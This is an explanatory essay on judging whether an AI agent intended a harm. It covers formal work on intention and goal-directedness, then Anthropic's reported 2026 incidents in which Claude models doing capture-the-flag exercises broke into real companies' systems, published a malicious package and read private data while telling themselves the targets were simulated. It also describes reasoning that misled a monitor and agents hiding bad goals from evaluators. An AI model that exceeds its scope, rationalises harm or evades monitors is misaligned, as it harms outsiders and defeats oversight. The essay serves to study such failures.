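To separate the two goals, the investigator needs a situation where they lead to different actions. Suppose a copy of the server also contains an 80 GB folder of old video files that nobody needs, and the agent may delete only one folder. An agent trying to free space should choose the videos, but might delete the backups by mistake in 5% of replays. An agent trying to destroy the backups would still delete them in 90%. If the agent deletes the backups, the odds that it was trying to destroy them rise by a factor of 18, which raises the probability from 1% to 15%. If it deletes the videos, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

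The useless folder has to be clearly the better choice. If it were also 60 GB, an agent that ignored the backups would have no reason to prefer either folder and would delete the backups about half the time. Seeing an agent delete them would then raise the odds that the harm was intended by a factor of only 1.8.

The investigator can also store a second copy of the backups on another machine and tell the agent about it. Deleting the folder then frees as much space as before but no longer destroys anything.

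| Situation | Agent wants only space | Agent wants only to destroy the backups | Agent wants both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No other large folder | Deletes the backup folder | Deletes the backup folder | Deletes the backup folder |
| A larger useless folder | Deletes the useless folder | Deletes the backup folder | Depends on which it wants more |
| Backups also stored elsewhere | Deletes the backup folder | Has no reason to delete it | Deletes the backup folder |

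Suppose an agent deletes a folder of backups, which frees disk space. To test whether the loss of the backups attracted the agent, an investigator can rerun the task with a useless folder of the same size that it could delete instead. To test whether space alone was enough of a reason, the investigator can rerun the task with a second copy of the backups stored elsewhere, so that deleting the folder frees space without losing the data. An agent that wanted both the space and the loss would still delete the folder in the second test, so an investigator who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that the harm was unintended.

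The factor of 18 compares only two explanations, and there may be a third. The agent might delete the first large folder in alphabetical order, and "backups" comes before "videos". It would then delete the backups in every replay, making the investigator increasingly confident in the wrong explanation. Renaming the folders would reveal the mistake, so a few replays of several situations are usually more informative than many replays of one.

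### How many goals fit the same behaviour?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general problem of working backwards from an agent's behaviour to its reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. For the agent's action $a_1$ in state $s$ to be optimal, it must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action $a$ leads to:

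$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards if it keeps behaving the same way, with later rewards discounted. This total is a weighted sum of the rewards in the various states, so every condition of this kind is a linear inequality. If a reward function satisfies all the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of it, and the sum of any two such functions satisfies them too. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every action is then equally good. The observed behaviour is therefore always consistent with more than one reward function.

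In the disk example, let $u$ be the value the agent places on 60 GB of free space and $d$ the value it places on destroying the backups. A negative $d$ means that it would rather keep them. Deleting the folder is at least as good as doing nothing if

$$u+d\ge 0$$

This holds for an agent that values only space ($u=10$, $d=0$), one that values only destruction ($u=0$, $d=10$), and one that assigns negative value to destroying the backups but values the space more ($u=10$, $d=-8$).

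If the agent can also delete the useless 80 GB folder, and it values space in proportion to its amount, deleting that folder is worth $4u/3$. If it deletes the backups anyway, then $u+d\ge 4u/3$, so $d\ge u/3$. Together with the first inequality, this means that $d$ is positive unless the agent cares about neither outcome. If it deletes the useless folder instead, then $d\le u/3$, which rules out a strong wish to destroy the backups but not a weak one. Adding this situation narrows the set of possible reward functions considerably, but infinitely many still fit.

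### Separating goals from errors

These inequalities assume that the agent always picks the best action for its goal, but real agents make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns it into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. An investigator sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to recover both $R$ and $p$.

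For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The deletion is therefore consistent with an agent that wants free disk space and chooses well, an agent that wants a full disk and always chooses the worst action for that goal, and an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

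Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, even though they sound absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program can generate the behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into a fixed rule with zero reward, so the fixed rule is always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants space and chooses well" is about as simple as "wants a full disk and always chooses badly". These results hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the fixed rule.

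Observing an agent in more varied situations can't show whether it intended a harm. An agent that wants a full disk but always picks the worst action for that goal behaves exactly like one that wants free space and pursues it competently, no matter which folders the investigator adds.

The result is less damaging to an investigation than it may seem, because nobody seriously suspects the agent of wanting a full disk. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair" and that progress requires assumptions about goals or planning that observation can't supply. People make such assumptions whenever they judge each other's aims, and they often agree. If an agent follows instructions competently in other tasks, it seems reasonable to assume that it usually does what serves its goals.

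With a more specific assumption, varied situations can be very informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume *entropy regularisation*, under which an agent chooses better actions more often but with some randomness. They show that observing the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. In the simplest case, the ratio between the probabilities of two choices depends only on how much more the agent values one of them:

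$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choice 1})}{P(\text{choice 2})}=\text{value of choice 1}-\text{value of choice 2}$$

Suppose the backups are also stored elsewhere, and the agent deletes the folder in 90 of 100 replays and does nothing in the other ten. Then $u=\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With the 80 GB folder available instead, the agent deletes the backups in 30 of 100 replays and the useless folder in 70, so $u+d-4u/3=\ln(30/70)$, or about −0.85. This gives a $d$ of about −0.1, so the agent seems almost indifferent to the backups. With this few replays, the 95% interval for $d$ runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, so the agent may slightly dislike or like destroying them.

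This calculation still depends on the agent's errors being random. An agent that cares a lot about backups but often doesn't notice what a folder contains could make the same 30 deletions. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about backups.

### What it means to intend an outcome

So far, the investigator has been trying to find out what the agent wants. A definition of intention is also needed to say which results of an action the agent was aiming at. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who intends an outcome would not have acted if the action had made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. In their version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with action $a$ if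 guaranteeing that outcome under some other action $a'$ would make $a'$ just as good:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',\ \text{outcome fixed as } a \text{ would have made it}]$$

$U$ is the agent's utility, or how much it values the result. If an agent acts for several reasons, the investigator may need to hold several outcomes fixed at once. This set has to be as small as possible, or irrelevant side effects would count as intended.

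Suppose that deleting the folder is worth 10 to the agent, and compare this with doing nothing:

| What the agent values | Delete the folder | Do nothing, but the space is freed anyway | Do nothing, but the backups are lost anyway | What the agent intends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space (10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | Free space |
| Destroying the backups (10) | 10 | 0 | 10 | Loss of the backups |
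| Space (6) and destroying the backups (4) | 10 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| Space (10), which becomes free only once no backups exist | 10 | 10 | 10 | Both |

In the first row, the loss of the backups is a by-product even if the agent knew they were in the folder. Losing them some other way would not have freed any space, so the agent would still have wanted to delete the folder.

The last row describes a different server. Its software reserves 60 GB for as long as any backup exists, so destroying the backups is the agent's means of getting the space. If somebody else destroyed them, the agent would have no reason to act. The agent has the same final goal in the first and last rows, and the backups are gone in both. The definition separates the two cases by how the loss is connected to the goal.

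An unintended loss can still be the agent's fault. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their definition, he does not intend to destroy the car. They also mention a broader notion, *indirect intent*, that covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An investigator who reports that a loss was "unintended" should say which notion of intent applies, because the owner of the lost property may reasonably hear the word as an excuse.

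Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Both papers discuss an example in which Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way, he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Likewise, an agent that wanted to destroy the backups would not have done so intentionally if it thought the folder held old videos.

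The inferred intention also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. Suppose the agent deletes the backups although it could have deleted a useless folder of the same size. If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent intended to free space. But deleting the folder would have freed the same space, so if that is the alternative, the agent must have had another reason for choosing the backups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the investigator choose which alternatives to consider, and accept that people may disagree about the choice.

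Ward and colleagues also criticise the earlier paper's definition of when an agent intends an outcome. Under that definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. For example, a recommendation algorithm might get reward when a user watches videos, and the most reward when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch by falling asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend ordinary viewing, even though it chose the videos for that purpose. Under the newer definition, the algorithm intends the ordinary viewing and not the falling asleep, which seems right.

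### When the harm and the means are nearly the same event

Someone could object that the agent did use the destruction of the backups as a means, since removing the backup files is what freed the space. This depends on whether "removing the files" and "losing the backups" are one event or two.

Philosophers have argued about similar cases using the *doctrine of double effect*. The doctrine permits an action with good and bad effects if the good outweighs the bad and the person intends the good effects but does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The man's death does nothing to save the five, so it is a side effect. In the *loop* version, the side track leads back to the main track, and the five survive only because the trolley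 hits the man and stops. People typically judge diverting the trolley less acceptable in this version.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that their definition of intention gives two answers for the loop version of the trolley problem. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the impact is enough to stop the trolley. If the model has only a variable for his death, the person intends the death. They suggest that the simpler model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

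This can be abused, since a clever enough defender can usually separate a harm from the means by adding a variable. For AI agents, an investigator can check whether the separation is reasonable by trying to build a situation in which the means occurs without the harm. This is easy for the backups, because copying them elsewhere first lets the agent free the space without losing them. The loss therefore seems to be a by-product, although perhaps a reckless one.

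Suppose the owner asks the agent to improve the shop's ratings page, and the agent deletes a customer's truthful complaint. Keeping other customers from reading the complaint is both the harm and the agent's means of improving the page. No realistic test could separate the two, so the investigator should treat the harm as intended, even if someone insists that the agent's only goal was a nicer page.

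### Fixing an outcome and watching what changes

These definitions refer to the agent's utilities and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was at least part of its reason for acting.

In the disk example, the investigator could add 60 GB to the disk before the agent acts. If the agent then leaves the folder alone, its aim was to free space. To test whether the agent wanted the backups lost, the investigator could erase their encryption key, which makes them permanently unreadable but leaves the files taking up space. If the agent still deletes the files, it wasn't doing so to destroy the backups.

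Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent makes the best possible choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when that gives it more utility. Real agents don't fully meet these conditions, but the test can still be informative. One agent learned to play the video game CoinRun in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them.

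Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin, unless the user was allergic. This suggests it had been trying to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". The model stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. These demonstrations used individual conversations, so they don't show how often the model behaves this way.

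In one demonstration that went wrong, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

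The same thing could easily happen with the backups. An agent that reads that the encryption key is gone also learns that the folder contains backups. If it behaves differently, it may be reacting to the word "backups" rather than to the lost key. A better experiment would mention the backups in both versions and change only whether they can still be read.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers ask whether a system is pursuing goals at all, and how strongly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would choose a different price if its customers changed.

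In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, so going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should start going left. An algorithm uses the results of many such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

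An investigator can help separate an agent's aims from incidental effects by changing how the environment works and seeing whether the agent adapts once it knows about the change. Suppose deleted files on the shop's server now go to a recycle bin on the same disk, so deleting a folder no longer frees any space. A fixed clean-up script would keep deleting folders. An agent that aims to free space, and knows about the bin, would empty it or look for another solution. Many trained systems can't adapt after training, in which case Kenton and colleagues would count the training process as part of the agent. A language model can often adapt during a run because it reads a description of its situation.

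MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), asks how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice $x$ among $k$ options in situation $s$, the prediction is

$$\pi_\beta(x\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(x,s)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{\beta U(x',s)}}$$

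where $U$ is the utility of each option under the supposed goal and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better ones. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_U=\max_\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\beta(x\mid s)\big]-\ln\frac{1}{k}$$

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options.

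The agent that deletes the backup folder in 90% of replays, and does nothing in the rest, scores 0.37 for both the goal of freeing space and the goal of destroying the backups, because both goals predict the same choices. It also scores 0.37 for the goal of *preserving* the backups, because $\beta$ can be negative and an agent that reliably fails at a goal is as predictable as one that reliably succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues mention that agents that reliably fail could be given a negative score.

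Varying the situation helps here too. If the backups are also stored elsewhere in half of the replays, and the agent still deletes the folder 90% of the time, the score for space remains 0.37. The score for destroying the backups falls to 0.18, because that goal gives no reason to delete the folder when copies exist. Comparing the scores of rival goals is better than calculating only this second score, which is still above zero and might lead an investigator to wrongly conclude that the agent had some wish to destroy the backups.

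An agent can also seem to pursue an outcome for its own sake when that outcome is only a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect its goal only through some intermediate outcome, the agent seems at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the goal. On the server that frees space only once no backups exist, the agent would therefore score at least as high on goal-directedness towards the state of the backups as towards the space. A high score can help identify goal-directed harm but can't show whether the harm was an end or a means.

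The MEG score also depends on what the investigator measures. If the investigator leaves the backups out of the variables, the score cannot reveal an interest in them. An easy task provides little evidence either way, because many ways of acting would succeed. Calculating MEG generally requires trying out different ways of acting in the environment, so a transcript is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only in a small grid world and warn that it may be impractical in complex environments.

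### Tests on language models

Success at a task depends on ability as well as effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow}-\text{random performance}}$$

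A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly.

The tasks involved stacking virtual blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors on this test to simulate how tall its towers would have been if it had measured as carefully in the larger task. If random towers average 14 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm, its score is 2/3.

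Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Prompts designed to motivate the models helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores may be a poor guide to current agents.

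The investigator could use the method to help explain the lost backups by showing the agent the folder and asking only what it contains. If the agent nearly always recognises the backups, but never opens the folder when asked to free space, it could have avoided the accident by looking. That would point to carelessness rather than a desire to destroy the backups or an inability to recognise them.

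A high performance score isn't necessarily reassuring, though. If the score measures only the amount of space freed, an agent that knowingly deletes the backups can still get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require an agent to avoid some ways of achieving its goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as AI systems become more capable, because a capable agent with bad goals may behave well to avoid scrutiny or modification. In the disk example, an agent that wanted to destroy the backups might notice that the 80 GB folder was a test and delete the useless videos instead, which would wrongly lower the investigator's suspicion. The paper therefore evaluates a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

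### How people judge side effects

Since the formal methods are hard to apply, an investigator may ask people to read what the agent did and judge whether the harm was intentional. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003, *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*) suggests caution about such judgments. Some participants read a story in which the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme *helps* the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

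In both stories, the chairman acts for the same reason and foresees the side effect. Yet Knobe reports that 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Other researchers have found the same pattern with different stories, cultures and age groups, according to a review, *The Knobe Effect*.

The chairman intended neither side effect under Ward and colleagues' definition. Ordinary speakers may use "intentionally" partly to express blame. If so, they aren't making a mistake, but an investigator can't learn from their answers what the chairman was aiming at. Similarly, the seriousness of the loss might lead people to say that the agent destroyed the backups intentionally. If the folder had contained a virus that nobody knew how to remove, the same people might call its destruction a lucky side effect.

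Adding more raters wouldn't stop the labels from partly measuring how bad the outcome was. If each of three independent raters had an 82% chance of calling a foreseen harm intentional, a majority would do so 91% of the time. If the side effect were helpful instead, and each rater had a 23% chance of calling it intentional, a majority would do so only 13% of the time. The raters would often agree, and a scanner trained to match them would look accurate despite this bias.

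It is probably better to ask raters narrower questions, such as whether the agent knew what the folder contained and whether it would still have deleted the folder if the backups had been safe elsewhere. The investigator can also show some raters a version of the run in which the same deletion does some good. If the two groups' answers about the agent's aim differ, the labels aren't a reliable measure of intent.

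## What do stated reasoning and follow-up experiments add about intent?

If a developer has kept an agent's chain of thought, an investigator can read the reasons the agent gave for its actions. If the developer has also kept the model, the investigator can replay the run, question the agent, or change what it sees. Anthropic did all of this with its own security incidents in 2026, and its conclusions about them changed between July and September.

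In each incident, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The instructions wrongly said that the agent had no internet access.

### The July verdict

On 30 July, Anthropic judged three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. (The harness is the software that runs the model.) Anthropic mainly argued that the models had held a false but arguably reasonable belief. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation, and for most of each run they reasoned about the real systems they found as if these were part of the exercise.

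The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. In all four runs of this exercise, it recognised that the system was real and carried on, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package. It wrote early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them.

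An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, decided it was a sealed copy, and broke into a stranger's system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic saw the model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism" but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

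### One package, several effects

Mythos 5's package had several effects, and the agent did not intend all of them in the same sense. It intended publication on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, as a means. The agent expected the fictional company's computers to install the package, and its plan could not have worked unless the package was published.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them. The agent was waiting for a different victim, and its plan didn't need any of these companies to install the package, so the first effect on them was incidental. It was still foreseeable, because the agent had written that publishing on the real internet would be an attack.

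One of the 15 systems leaked its company's credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the company's live database. This was deliberate, because the agent chose to enter a particular system to try to get closer to the flag.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 meant to break into a *real* company. It described the security scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. If it believed this, it intended to enter the database but not to harm a real business. The answer therefore depends on how far its stated belief can be trusted.

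### The September reassessment

By the end of August, Anthropic had become less sure of its July conclusion. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two preliminary alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

In its full assessment, published in September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two failings in the models' behavior. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and the other was recklessness. Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise.

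The assessment also described a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's system, collected credentials and read one person's private information. In 87% of its reasoning passages, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, although it never described its surroundings as a simulation. It raised the possibility that the systems belonged to somebody unrelated in only 1% of passages. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, largely because the model kept trying to stop. Anthropic has not yet studied the case in the same depth.

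### Was the belief in a simulation reasonable?

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on real systems by showing each result its tools had returned during the run, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the agent clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% to the simulation and said nothing either way about the other 27%.

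This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer, whereas the agent could ignore the question. The agent had also read instructions saying it was in a simulation, and a sensible reader would take those into account.

But even an agent that trusted the instructions should eventually have changed its mind. Suppose the instructions leave an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results were independent, five of them would multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, and the probability that the internet was real would rise from 1% to 71%. Results from a good simulation would not be independent, because its designers would try to get many details right at once, so five results should count for less. However, Mythos 5 saw such results over hundreds of actions. It also spent much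 of the run on tasks that an exercise would be unlikely to include, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

The research model showed a weaker form of the same bias. Its copies took 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the agent during its long deliberation. When Anthropic replayed that deliberation, the model again concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was reproducible.

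This habit may have an innocent source. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model may have learned to assume a simulation when it is unsure. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training data and did not find a definite one.

### Changing the evidence and watching the agent

A belief can be the reason for an action even if it is badly founded. To test whether a belief had caused an action, Anthropic edited the transcripts at important moments, let the models continue from there, and had a language model judge what they did. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, evidence to the contrary should have made it attack less often.

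| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Added evidence that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added one line stating flatly that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays |
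| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added a record showing a business several years old | It engaged with the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, on recognising the real company | Replaced the company's name with an invented one | It backed off within ten actions in 0% of replays, compared with 5.5% before |
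| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in 100% |

The first result changed the verdict on Mythos 5 the most. The added evidence changed what the agent wrote about its situation but had no clear effect on what it did, so its belief in a simulation can't have been the whole reason for the attack. Telling it outright that the system was real did stop it from publishing the package by its original route. If it had wanted to harm outsiders, it would have had no reason to stop, but if it had cared a lot about them, it would have stopped sooner. It seems to have cared about real victims only when it could no longer doubt that they were real, which can fairly be called recklessness.

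Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. It stopped when it learned that it had no permission, which supports the view that it had thought it was authorised. But it had done almost nothing to check. In replays of the original situation, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

The research model's decision to stop encouraged Anthropic in July, but a stopping rate of 5.5% makes it look much less reassuring. If the agent had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, since $0.945^{12} \approx 0.5$. If its decisions are strongly correlated, a copy that carries on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

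In another experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. If its goal had been to break into other people's systems, it would have had little reason to quit. It therefore seems to have broken in to finish a task that it saw no acceptable way to abandon.

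Momentum from the agent's own activity also seems to have played a part. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the agent stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. With no reminder, it never stopped. The agent understood the rule but often failed to follow it after a few more turns.

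One weakness of these experiments is that each replay starts from a transcript that already contains a long series of harmful actions, so the model may just be continuing the pattern. The edits may also look artificial. Anthropic could not check every verdict from its language-model judges and advises trusting differences between conditions more than absolute rates. The difference between 69% and 23% for Opus 4.7 is therefore more reliable than either number alone.

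### Starting again in a simulation

To avoid starting from an old transcript, Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

In every harmful run, the model had written that its surroundings were fake in some way, and in these runs it was right. A model that harms only simulated victims may be harmless in the real world, or it may readily decide that its victims are simulated, whether or not they are. Simulated runs can't show which is true, and nobody can run the decisive test because it would require real victims.

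The open connection was certainly a necessary cause of the incidents, but the model's dispositions matter too, because some models did severe harm far more often than others in the same simulated situation. This comparison is still a useful response to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations because one partner had built all four exercises.

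METR is reviewing all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The review's initial eight weeks, counted from the September report, end in early November. Until METR publishes its findings, the only detailed assessment of the models' motives is from Anthropic, which built them.

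### Asking the agent

Anthropic also interrupted the runs at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time the agent published the package. The agent apparently knew of the risk when it made the decision and later stopped recognizing it.

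When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain if the agent was simply reporting what it believed.

When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. When the model contradicted itself, its two answers couldn't both be honest reports of one fixed belief. It might have been insincere in one of them, or it might have had no fixed belief and given whatever answer followed most naturally from the latest question.

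Opus 4.7 illustrates the second possibility. When asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the permission did not. The follow-up question strongly hinted at the right answer, so the model's answer shows that it could recognise the problem, but not that it had done so during the attack.

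An agent's answer about a hypothetical case can also be a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. An agent's promise not to attack real systems offers little assurance if it can so easily decide that a system isn't real.

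### What can a chain of thought prove?

Experiments on simpler tasks had already shown that models leave out influences on their answers when they write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that an expert favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of these environments their chains of thought mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

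These models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. However, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that if a task is too hard for a model to do without written reasoning, the reasoning has to contain the steps that matter. Mythos 5's attack was long, and the model could hardly have planned its package over hundreds of actions without writing about it. The chain of thought is therefore good evidence of what an agent planned, but weaker evidence of *why* it chose that plan, because the agent could have carried out the same plan without writing a justification.

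A statement is also better evidence of what an agent believes when it gets in the way of the task. A sentence like "this would be a real attack" is less likely to be a convenient excuse than "this is only a simulation", which removes an obstacle to finishing. When Mythos 5 wrote sentences of the first kind, it showed that it understood what its plan would mean on the real internet. Its repeated claims that it was in a simulation showed much less about what it believed.

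Such excuses can mislead language models that monitor other agents. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. It therefore seems sensible to run a monitor both with and without the chain of thought, and to look closely at runs where the verdicts differ.

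Anthropic tried to look beyond the written reasoning with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. This result is less striking than it looks because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking seems slightly odd after what happened in July. The edited replays are probably the strongest evidence in the assessment because they don't depend on the model's account of itself.

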